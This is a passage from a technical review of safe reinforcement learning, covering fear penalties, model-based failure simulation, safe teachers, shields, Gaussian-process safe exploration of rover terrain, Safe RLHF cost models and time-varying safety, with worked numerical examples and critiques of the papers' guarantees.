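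A theorem in the paper limits how much reward an agent can lose by using intrinsic fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the policy that is optimal with the fear penalty earns at most λε less average reward per step than the best policy. For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 with the λ used in the Atari games (0.5) and 0.4 with the λ used in the hill game (40). The theorem assumes an accurate fear model and does not bound the number of catastrophes during training.

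A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model, which shrink as the number of labelled states grows. But the proof contains a constant of 3,200, so if the fear model had a VC dimension (a measure of a classifier's flexibility) of 1,000, the bound on its error would fall below 100 per cent only after more than 3.2 million labelled states.

With intrinsic fear, the agent still has to experience real catastrophes to fill its danger buffer. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a few examples of dangerous behaviour from a "parent", as young animals learn fear from others. Each example is a short sequence of images. A network with an external memory compares the agent's last three images with the stored examples, and the agent receives a negative reward in proportion to the similarity.

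Sanchez and colleagues tested the method in a simulated sidewalk task where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and death ends the episode without any penalty. The agent learned to avoid the fatal states. Changing the threshold at which the fear response starts produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. The agent itself needs to fail less often, but someone has to know in advance what a dangerous sequence looks like.

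### Failing in a learned model

Thomas and colleagues have the agent make many of its mistakes in simulation, using a model that it learns from its own experience. Their algorithm, SMBPO, first collects some data with a random policy and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode in the real environment and store the data.
2. Fit several neural networks to all the data so far. Each predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.
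3. Starting from states the agent has really visited, simulate ten steps of the current policy, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction.
4. Assign every state in the failure set, real or simulated, the value of paying their penalty C for ever, −C/(1 − γ).
5. Update the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated data.

If a walking robot is about to fall, the simulation can predict the fall, and the penalty lowers the value of the actions that lead to it. The designer has to supply a rule for recognising a failure from a predicted state, for example from the height and angle of the robot's body. A sensor that registers a hard landing is not enough. The simulation also has to be long enough to reach the failure, but longer simulations are less accurate because each prediction builds on the errors of the one before. Simulating ten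 steps worked slightly better than simulating five.

The experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots were rewarded for moving forwards, minus a small amount for effort. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. A failure ended the episode. Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with the same model-based algorithm without a penalty, with a version that used an alive bonus instead, and with four safe methods that do not learn a model. One was a Lagrangian method, and another, Recovery RL, switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger.

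Averaged over five runs, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than the four safe methods, with far fewer failures during training. Its advantage may come from its learned model as well as from the penalty, since none of the other four methods had a model. The comparison with the unpenalised version of SMBPO is better evidence for the penalty. That version learned about as quickly but failed more often.

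None of this makes the first episodes safe, because the model cannot predict falls until it has suitable data. A wrong model can also hide a danger later on. The braking car from earlier needs 6 cells to stop from a speed of 4. If the model predicts that the brakes reduce the speed by 2 per second instead of 1, the simulated car stops after only 2 cells. With a pedestrian 5 cells ahead, the model predicts that the car can still stop in time, so the agent learns to keep its speed until it is too late. A real collision would provide data to correct the model. If the model instead underestimates the brakes, the car brakes too early, which is safe but lowers the return.

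The paper's theorem for imperfect models applies to a more cautious algorithm, in which the model predicts a set of possible next states that must include the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set, so these values are never higher than the true ones. If the penalty is large enough, every unsafe action is worth less than r_min/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the lowest reward forever. So if the best action has a cautious value of at least this much, it must be safe. Where the model is very uncertain, there may be no action that reaches this value, and the theorem then does not guarantee safety.

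In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because taking the worst made the agent too cautious to explore well. The guarantee therefore does not cover the algorithm they tested.

An appendix sketches an extension to random outcomes, but its formula for the penalty does not work. The formula divides by qγ^H − p, where p is the risk level above which an action counts as unsafe and q is the minimum probability that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. According to the appendix, q cannot be larger than p, so the divisor is always negative. As a result, when rewards are between 0 and 1, no positive penalty satisfies the inequality used to derive the formula.

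### Starting from a safe policy

Another way to reduce failures is to start with a safe policy and improve it in small steps. García and Fernández's 2012 paper did this with an algorithm called PI-SRL. It needs a *teacher*, which in their experiments was an automatic controller that did each task safely but far from optimally.

The agent first learns to imitate the teacher. It stores pairs of states and actions, and when it meets a new state, it looks for the nearest stored one. If the distance is below a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the agent takes the stored action. Otherwise the teacher acts, and the agent stores the new pair. In a parking task and a pole-balancing task, the agent almost never needed the teacher after about 50 episodes, and it had not failed until then.

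It is important for the agent to ask the teacher for help in unknown states. When García and Fernández simply recorded 100 episodes of the helicopter controller, they got 600,000 state-action pairs, but an agent that always copied the action from the nearest pair crashed continually. Small errors took it to states the teacher had never visited, where the nearest pair was a poor guide.

In the second stage, the agent adds random noise to its stored actions to look for better ones. The size of the noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes. If the noise leads it to an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The agent learns only from episodes whose return is close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected. García and Fernández recommend starting with very little noise and raising σ until the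 policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great.

In the parking task, where a car has to drive around an obstacle into a garage, the teacher earned an average return of 4.75 per attempt. With the best noise setting, the agent averaged about 6.1 over 500 attempts, but it hit a wall or the obstacle in about 79 of them. With much less noise, it had no collisions but hardly improved on the teacher. With ten times as much noise as the best setting, it had more collisions and a lower return.

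The helicopter results were better. The teacher's average return was about −78,000 per episode, where zero would be perfect. With a medium amount of noise, the agent averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes without crashing. With more noise it averaged about −15,000 but sometimes crashed. The method that had won a 2009 competition on the same task did slightly better, at about −14,000, but crashed significantly more often. So a safe start allowed a large improvement without failures, though it did not produce the best possible policy.

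These results depend on how good the teacher is. When the teacher was a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally, the agent still learned a nearly optimal policy, but crashed more along the way. When the teacher crashed in almost every episode, the agent crashed even more and got stuck with a worse policy. Safety also depends on conditions staying the same as during imitation. When García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the car's steering, the stored policy hit the wall repeatedly even with σ = 0.

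The threshold θ is another weak point because, as García and Fernández point out in their survey, an agent that asks for help only after crossing it may ask too late. A later version of their method makes the agent more likely to ask as it moves away from known states. The agent also needs a measure of distance under which nearby states call for similar actions. If a small difference in position separates a safe state from a cliff, following the nearest example may be dangerous.

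### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield* blocks unsafe actions, so the agent does not have to learn to avoid them by failing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from a formal specification, which is a safety rule precise enough for a computer to check, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe.

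In the braking car example, the specification is that the car must never reach the pedestrian's cell. Under full braking, the car travels 6 more cells from speed 4, 3 from speed 3, 1 from speed 2 and 0 from speed 1. The shield therefore allows an action only if, after the car has moved at its new speed, its distance to the pedestrian is greater than the braking distance from that speed.

Suppose the car is travelling at speed 3 and a pedestrian stands 8 cells ahead. Accelerating to 4 would leave 4 cells, fewer than the 6 needed for braking, so the shield blocks it. Keeping the speed at 3 would leave 5 cells, more than the 3 needed, so the shield allows it. The table shows an agent that always chooses the fastest action the shield allows.

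| Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | 5 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| 2 | 3 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| 1 | 2 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 1 | 1 | blocked | blocked | allowed |

The shield stops the car one cell short of the pedestrian, even if the agent has learned nothing yet. A penalty could teach the agent to stop only after real or simulated collisions. The agent can still choose among the actions the shield allows, so ordinary reinforcement learning can still improve the return.

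But a shield requires the designer to know much more than a penalty does. The designer needs the braking distances, or cautious estimates of them, before the first episode, and must also allow for everything the pedestrian might do. If he can walk towards the car at one cell per second, the three seconds of braking from a speed of 4 bring him 3 cells closer, and the car needs more than 9 cells of clear road instead of more than 6. The more possibilities the designer includes, the more harmless actions the shield blocks. If outcomes are random, every action may carry some risk, and a shield that allows no risk would then block them all. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore works with a permitted probability of failure.

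A shield that replaces actions without any signal to the agent can also leave the agent with a bad policy. If the shield always brakes the car in time, whatever the agent chooses, the agent has no reason to learn to brake and may hit a pedestrian once the shield is off. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes, so that the agent learns to avoid unsafe actions without having a collision, or keep the shield running after training.

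## When the unsafe states are not known in advance

Penalties and shields are not much use to a rover that lands on unmapped ground, because nobody can give it a list of the unsafe places. The rover has to stay intact from the first metre, so it has to judge the ground before driving onto it.

Researchers therefore replace the list of unsafe states with a *safety function*, which gives every state a number and counts it as safe if that number is at or above a threshold h. The rover does not know the function at the start, so it measures the value at its current state and predicts the values of the surrounding states. It enters a state only if the predicted value, minus a margin for error, is above h. Unlike a penalty, which discourages the rover from entering unsafe states, this rule forbids any state that the rover cannot yet show to be safe.

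### Predicting safety from nearby measurements

The usual tool for such predictions is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. It combines an expected value for each state before any measurement with a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the values of any two states are related. With a typical kernel, neighbouring states have similar values, and the values of distant states are almost unrelated.

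Suppose a rover stands on cell 1 of a straight track over soft ground. The safety value of a cell is the weight its ground can bear beyond the weight of the rover, so the threshold is 0. The true values of cells 1 to 5 are 3.0, 2.4, 1.6, 0.7 and −0.3, and the rover would sink in cell 5. Before measuring anything, the Gaussian process expects a value of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2. The kernel gives two cells at a distance of d a correlation of

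ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the *length scale*. With ℓ = 2, the correlation is 0.88 for neighbours, 0.61 at a distance of two cells and 0.14 at four.

If the rover measures a value y in cell 1 without error, the prediction for another cell becomes ρy, with a standard deviation of 2√(1 − ρ²). For cell 2, with y = 3, the prediction is 0.88 × 3 ≈ 2.65 and the standard deviation is 0.94. The *lower confidence bound* is the prediction minus a chosen number of standard deviations, here two. For cell 2 it is 0.77, which is above the threshold, so the rover may enter. For cell 3 it is −1.36, so the rover may not enter yet. The table shows what happens as the rover moves along the track and measures each cell it enters.

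| Cells measured | Next cell | Prediction | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.65 ± 1.88 | 0.77 | enter |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.43 ± 1.18 | 0.25 | enter |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 0.97 ± 0.86 | 0.11 | enter |
| 1 to 4 | 5 | −0.12 ± 0.68 | −0.80 | stay out |

The measurement in cell 2 raises the lower bound for cell 3 from −1.36 to 0.25, although the value it finds is lower than expected, because it reduces the uncertainty so much. With several noisy measurements y, the prediction and its variance are

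μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ(K + n²I)⁻¹y and σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ(K + n²I)⁻¹k(s),

where K holds the covariances between the measured states, k(s) those between s and the measured states, and n² is the variance of the noise. The variance depends on where the rover has measured but not on what it found there, so a planner can work out in advance which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

### Extending a safe set

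Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause turned this idea into an exploration algorithm called SafeMDP in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. It starts from a few states that the designer knows to be safe. It also uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. Each round has five steps:

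1. Compute a confidence interval for the safety value of every state, keeping the tightest bounds found so far.
2. Certify every state s for which some state s′ in the current safe set has a lower bound l(s′) with l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. Of the certified states, keep those that the agent can reach in one move from the current safe set and from which it can get back to that set through certified states. These states form the new safe set.
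4. Find the *expanders*, the states in the safe set where a measurement at the top of the confidence interval would certify at least one new state.
5. Travel along the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval, measure there and update the Gaussian process.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

On the track, the true values never change by more than 1 between neighbouring cells, so L = 1 is a correct bound. From a measurement of 3 in cell 1, the rover can certify all cells up to three away, because 3 − 3 × 1 = 0. It visits cells 2, 3 and 4 one after another, since the safe set grows by only one move per round. In cell 4 it measures 0.7 and stops, because it would need at least 1 there to certify cell 5. It would also have stopped if cell 5 were safe, with a true value of 0.5. An algorithm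 that has to avoid every unsafe state can explore only the part of the safe region that it can certify under its assumptions.

Reachability matters because a safe state may lie behind unsafe ones. The need for a way back is less obvious. In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer asked why an agent that is always in a safe state should have to return. Suppose there is a ledge between cells 3 and 4 that the rover can drive down but not up. Cell 4 is safe, but the only way out of it leads to cell 5. If the rover has to keep moving, cell 4 is outside the viability kernel. If it can stand still, it survives but never explores again. Step 3 excludes cell 4 in both cases. The algorithm therefore keeps the agent inside the viability kernel without computing it, but only because the state each action leads to is known exactly.

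The 2016 algorithm only maps the safe region and does not maximise a return. A later algorithm can then use ordinary planning within that region, with no penalty for failure, because the plan contains only certified states.

### The guarantee and the rover test

Turchetta and colleagues prove two results that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. First, the agent never visits a state below the threshold. Second, after a limited number of measurements, the safe set contains every state that any algorithm could certify with measurements of accuracy ε, and every state in the set is truly safe and reachable.

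The proof needs very wide confidence intervals. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and after t measurements

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ).

B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. This norm measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. γ is the most information that t measurements can give about the function. Even if γ were only 1, the intervals after 525 measurements would have to extend almost 500 standard deviations either side to keep the failure probability within 5 per cent.

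They tested the algorithm on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into cells of one square metre. The simulated rover could move in four directions. It was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set a more cautious threshold of 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. Safety depended on the move rather than the place, since the rover could drive down some slopes that it could not climb. The area contained a hill that was too steep and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

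After 525 rounds, SafeMDP had explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed:

- Without the requirement of a way back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
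- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.

In the rover test, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the intervals from the proof, and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. By their formula, a β of 2 gives intervals that extend about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. Under the model, a move that only just counts as safe then has about an 8 per cent chance of being steeper than 25 degrees. They wanted to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice, and on this map they were. But they also had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and reasonably fast, and a rover on unknown terrain can't safely try out several kernels, because a bad one could damage it. One of the NIPS reviewers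 asked how sensitive the results were to these settings.

### What replaces the failure set

The designer no longer has to list the unsafe states but has to supply other knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about the unknown system. The robot with two identical switches is an example of this.

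SafeMDP needs a safe starting state and exact knowledge of where each action leads. It also assumes that safety varies smoothly between states, which is false for many hazards. Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that the safety value jumps at an obstacle, so no finite Lipschitz constant L is correct there. The same is true at the end of the warehouse shelf. Finally, the safety of a state must not change, because SafeMDP never withdraws a state's certification. Wachi and colleagues removed this assumption two years later.

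Even where safety is smooth, the designer has to specify how smooth it is. Suppose the designer of the track rover sets L = 0.5 instead of 1. The algorithm then certifies cell 5 as safe from the first measurement, because 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, and again from the measurement of 0.7 in cell 4. The rover drives into cell 5 and sinks. Its first two measurements, 3.0 and 2.4, differ by more than 0.5, which proves the bound wrong, but the algorithm doesn't check for this. With L = 2, the rover is safe but stops in cell 3, one cell earlier than necessary. A designer who is unsure can choose a large L, but the rover will then leave more of the safe region unexplored.

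A wrong kernel is just as dangerous when the algorithm relies on the confidence intervals alone, as in the rover test. With a length scale of 8 cells instead of 2, the correlation between cells 1 and 5 rises to 0.88. After a single measurement in cell 1, cell 5 would therefore have a lower bound of 0.77 and count as safe. The rover would still have to cross cells 2 to 4 first, and its measurements there might correct the mistake. An engineer tuning a machine lacks this protection, because the algorithm can jump from one setting to any other it considers safe.

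This kind of tuning is called *safe Bayesian optimisation*, and SafeMDP grew out of its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when SafeOpt's users choose the width of the confidence intervals by rule of thumb. They generated 100 random functions and, for each one, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and drew an interval of two standard deviations around its predictions. On average, at least part of the true function lay outside the interval in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The results varied so much between functions that for some the interval must have failed in most cases.

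They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with a Lipschitz constant slightly above the true one, and report that 2,862 runs broke the safety threshold. The 95 per cent figure associated with an interval of two standard deviations applies to one prediction at one point, but safe exploration needs the interval to be right at every point and in every round. Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that uses intervals with a valid guarantee, and they count the 2016 rover test among those that do not.

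The theoretical intervals are hard to use because they depend on the norm bound B, which hardly anyone knows how to choose. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently cannot derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. An engineer may know how fast a temperature can rise, but not the norm of the temperature curve in a space defined by a kernel.

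### Weaker assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise, but not on the Gaussian process. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to measure next, so a bad kernel can waste measurements but cannot make an unsafe state look safe. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) used the algorithm to tune a car's steering controller, a safety-critical problem in the real world.

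Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, removed the Gaussian process altogether while keeping SafeMDP's conditions on reaching a state and getting back. Their algorithm predicts the safety of a state by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ of it, giving closer ones more weight if the designer wishes. Since the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance, each of these measurements is off by at most Lλ, apart from noise. The margin for error is therefore

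Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate.

This makes the assumptions easier to understand, but the first term never shrinks. On the track, with L = 1 and λ = 1, the margin would always be at least 1, which is more than the true value of cell 4. A smaller λ reduces the margin but leaves fewer measurements to average.

The method is also much faster than using a Gaussian process, because it only updates the averages of the states near each new measurement. With a Gaussian process, doubling the number of measurements takes about eight times as much computation. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the new method found nearly three times as many safe states as one based on Gaussian processes, in much less time and without any violations. Once it has mapped the safe region, it looks for a policy with a high return within that region. It still needs a safe start,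 known transitions and a correct L.

Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is easier to estimate from data than a norm. Fiedler and colleagues had already objected that estimating it requires measurements, each of which must also be safe. An estimate from the safe region also gives little information about a steep drop just outside it. The objection seems right for a machine that must never fail, unless the estimate comes from earlier experience with similar machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) likewise says that finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is not trivial in practice.

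*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the norm bound during exploration. Its algorithm generates random functions that agree with the measurements so far, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the largest norms as the bound. According to the paper's theorem, 64 random functions are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the bound has at least a 90 per cent probability of being high enough. The algorithm never lowers its bound, so a few reassuring measurements cannot make it less cautious.

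Tokmak and colleagues proved that exploration with this bound is safe with high probability, and used it to tune controllers in simulations and on a real pendulum. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If the true function has a kind of sudden drop that is rare in the random functions, the bound may be too low. The designer therefore has to choose a way of generating functions that resemble the real one, instead of guessing the bound directly.

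*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends exploration with Gaussian processes to environments where actions have random outcomes. It too lets the designer fix the width of the confidence intervals in practice, on the grounds that a large enough value has kept earlier systems safe.

### Costs learned from human judgements

A language model can produce more harmful answers than anyone could list, and no sensor can detect harm. Developers commonly train such models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two.

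"Safe RLHF" had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. It used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model, which learns to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The language model was then trained to maximise reward while keeping cost under a limit, with a Lagrange multiplier adjusting the penalty for cost. After three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, human evaluators judged the answers significantly more helpful and less harmful.

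Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because the stricter rule is hard to enforce. Costs here can be negative, so even a limit of zero permits some harmful answers, because an answer with a cost of −3 can offset one with a cost of 3.

Later work changed how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty weight, applied only when the average cost of a batch of answers exceeds the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates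 its answer.

All of these methods depend on the learned cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) states the usual assumption that every answer has a true cost and that people's judgements reflect that cost with some random error. If one answer's cost is higher by 2, people should judge it more harmful about 88 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who all overlook the same danger violate this assumption, and the learned cost will then leave out that danger too. The penalty for such an answer is zero or negative, however large the multiplier.

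Measuring the result with the same cost model cannot reveal the model's mistake. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a collection of such human judgements, reports that this kind of training lowered costs, as measured by the learned cost model. The human evaluation by Dai and colleagues is better evidence because it does not depend on the cost model. Errors can also persist for years because researchers reuse these models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its cost signal from a model that Dai and colleagues released.

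## When the safety of a state changes with time

A solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole may be in sunlight now and, without moving, in shadow a few hours later. Its first measurement of the light was correct, but the place is no longer safe. SafeMDP would still treat it as safe because it never withdraws a state's certification.

### A penalty with a timetable

A penalty can still work if the designer knows when the sunlight will disappear. Suppose the rover drives along a track of five cells at one cell per step. Cell 1 always has sunlight, and cells 2 to 5 go dark at step 10. If the state is only the rover's cell, no fixed failure set is right, because cell 5 is safe at step 6 and unsafe at step 10. If the state also includes the step, the failure set contains cells 2 to 5 at every step from 10 onwards, and it never changes.

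Suppose the rover earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 5. To reach cell 1 by step 10, it has to leave right after step 6. If it stays, it earns 3 more, for steps 7, 8 and 9, before the cell goes dark. Without discounting, any penalty above 3 makes it leave in time. Cell 5 at step 7 is already outside the viability kernel, even though it is still sunlit, because the rover can no longer reach cell 1 in time.

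The warehouse robot can avoid the technicians in the lift shaft in the same way if the designer adds the time of day to its state. Heavily penalising unsafe states therefore does not by itself assume that safety stays the same, as Wachi and colleagues wrote in 2018.

Changes in safety are harder to handle when nobody can look them up in advance. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding time to the state is trivial when the agent can go through the same period repeatedly. When it goes through the period only once, it cannot explore time at will as it explores space. The warehouse robot experiences two o'clock every day, but a lunar rover goes through each hour of its mission only once. A map of 10,000 cells over 200 steps has two million combinations of cell and step,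 and the rover can visit only 200 of them.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson give the agent a correct model of the present and a limit on how fast the rewards and transition probabilities can change. The agent then plans for the worst change the limit allows, as a chess program plans for its opponent's best move. This suits gradual change, but if the penalty is for a yes-or-no failure, the reward can drop by the whole penalty from one step to the next. A limit loose enough to allow that drop rules out very little.

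### How a measurement ages

Wachi and colleagues use measurements instead of the timetable. Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, extends SafeMDP to a safety function g(t, s) that depends on the step t as well as the place s. As before, a place is safe if its value is at least the threshold h, and a Gaussian process predicts the values the rover has not measured. The kernel must now describe how strongly the value at one place and time is related to the value at another place and time.

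A simple choice is to multiply the correlation for distance by a similar one for age:

ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) × exp(−u²/2m²),

where d is the distance, u is the age of the measurement in steps, and ℓ and m are the length scales for space and time. Take the rover on soft ground again, which expected a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 2 and then measured 3.0 in cell 1. If the rover stays there without measuring again and m is 10 steps, its knowledge of its own cell decays as follows.

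| Age of the measurement in steps | Correlation | Prediction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.87 ± 1.17 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 2.51 ± 2.20 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 2.35 ± 2.49 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.82 ± 3.18 | −1.36 |

After seven steps, the rover can no longer show that the ground under it is safe. A measurement taken ten steps ago is exactly as informative about the safety of its own cell as a new measurement is about the safety of a cell two places away.

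The kernel in the 2018 paper is a sum of three parts. One depends only on place, one depends only on time, and the third is a product like the one above. Without the product, the model would assume that any change over time is the same everywhere. It could not represent a moving shadow, which darkens one cell while it uncovers another. The part that depends only on place does not decay over time. With the settings of the paper's first test, the correlation between two values of the same cell is 0.91 one time step apart and 0.51 ten steps apart, and it never drops below 0.44. The model therefore assumes that something about every place is permanent, which seems reasonable for terrain and less so for light.

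### When the evidence expires

The algorithm also uses two hard limits. Safety can differ by at most L_s per unit of distance and change by at most L_t per step. If the rover has a lower bound l for place s′ at step t′, this is enough to certify place s at step t when

l − L_s × distance(s, s′) − L_t × (t − t′) ≥ h.

Suppose the lower bound on a cell's safety is 0.5 above the threshold, and safety changes by at most 0.1 per step. The evidence supports treating that cell as safe for 5 steps, since 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0. If safety can also differ by up to 0.1 between neighbouring cells, the same evidence supports treating a neighbouring cell as safe for only 4 steps, and the number falls by one for each further cell away.

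As the rover drives, both distance and time reduce its safety margin. If it relied on this one measurement, it could drive two cells away and arrive with a margin of 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. It could not drive three, because distance and time would together subtract 0.6. To go further it has to measure on the way, and the algorithm makes it measure after every move. SafeMDP has the rover measure only when it reaches a chosen target, which is harmless as long as nothing changes during the drive.

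A place can drop out of the safe set just because the evidence that it was safe is old, even if there is no evidence that it has become unsafe. It can come back later, but only if the rover can reach it from places still in the set.

### A safe place for the next step

SafeMDP admits a state only if the agent can get back from it to the previous safe set. This no longer helps if that set may be dark by the time the rover returns. The rover needs a place that will be safe when it arrives, so Wachi and colleagues would like to admit a state at step t only if the rover can get from it into the safe set of step t + 1 in one move.

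This definition is circular because the safe set of step t + 1 consists of places the rover can reach from the safe set of step t, which the algorithm is trying to compute. The safe set of step t + 1 also depends on a measurement the rover has not yet taken. The paper therefore uses a more cautious set, G, which contains the places that the evidence from step t − 1 already certifies as safe at step t + 1. A new measurement can only tighten the bounds, so under the model's assumptions it cannot remove a place from G.

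For example, let L_t be 0.1 and let neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.4. At step 0, the lower bound is 0.5 above the threshold for cell 2 and 0.15 above it for cell 3. At step 1, cell 3 still has a margin of 0.05, so the rover would be safe there. By step 2 that margin has fallen to −0.05, and the bound inferred from cell 2 is also below the threshold (0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1), so cell 3 can no longer be shown to be safe. Cell 2 still has a margin of 0.3 at step 2. The rover may therefore enter cell 3 at step 1 if it can drive straight back to cell 2. If it would have to drive down a ledge that it can't climb back up, the algorithm keeps it out of cell 3.

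Each step of ST-SafeMDP then runs as follows:

1. Update the Gaussian process and certify places for the current step.
2. Of these, keep the ones that the rover can reach in one move from the previous safe set and from which it can move to a place in G, or stay in one.
3. Find the expanders, the safe places where a measurement at the top of the confidence interval would certify a new place two steps ahead.
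4. Among the expanders one move away, go to the one with the highest sum of predicted safety and a multiple of its uncertainty. If there are none, choose by the same score among all safe places one move away.
5. Measure the safety there.

The printed pseudocode reverses the test in step 4, so it tries to pick an expander exactly when none exists. The paper's written explanation gives the order above.

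The score includes predicted safety because Wachi and colleagues aim to maximise the number of safe places, summed over all remaining steps, even if future measurements turn out badly. A place far above the threshold stays certified for longer, so it is counted at more steps. They derive a lower bound on this total by counting the places that are safe now and, for each later step, those among them that current evidence will still certify. Their Theorem 1 states this bound as an equality, but the proof only shows that the true total is at least as large. The scoring rule is a plausible way to raise the bound, but they do not prove that it finds the best move.

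### Two simulated tests

In the first test, the agent explored 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 cells whose safety values changed at random over time. It could move in four directions or stay still.

The second test used a square kilometre of terrain near the lunar south pole, divided into 10-metre cells. The rover's safety value was the brightness of its cell, scaled to between −0.5 and 1.5, and the threshold was −0.25. Orbital photographs of the same spot are scarce, so Wachi and colleagues interpolated between five to get 200 steps of about 1.8 hours each, for an assumed mission of 15 days.

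They compared the full method with four simpler ones, one of which used a kernel for place alone and so ignored time. Agents could keep exploring after a failure, so that every method took the same number of actions. In the table, *precision* is the share of the places an agent counted as safe that were safe, and *recall* is the share of the safe places that it counted as safe.

| Method | Grids: failures in 100 runs | Precision | Recall | Moon: unsafe actions | Precision | Recall |
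|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Time ignored | 36 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| No product kernel | 25 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| No safety rule | 100 | – | – | 55 | – | – |
| Random moves | 100 | – | – | 47 | – | – |

Taking time into account clearly made exploration safer on the grids, although no failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The product kernel mattered almost as much as including time at all, since the version without that kernel failed in a quarter of the runs. The agent with no safety rule learned the safety function most accurately, because it could measure wherever it was most uncertain.

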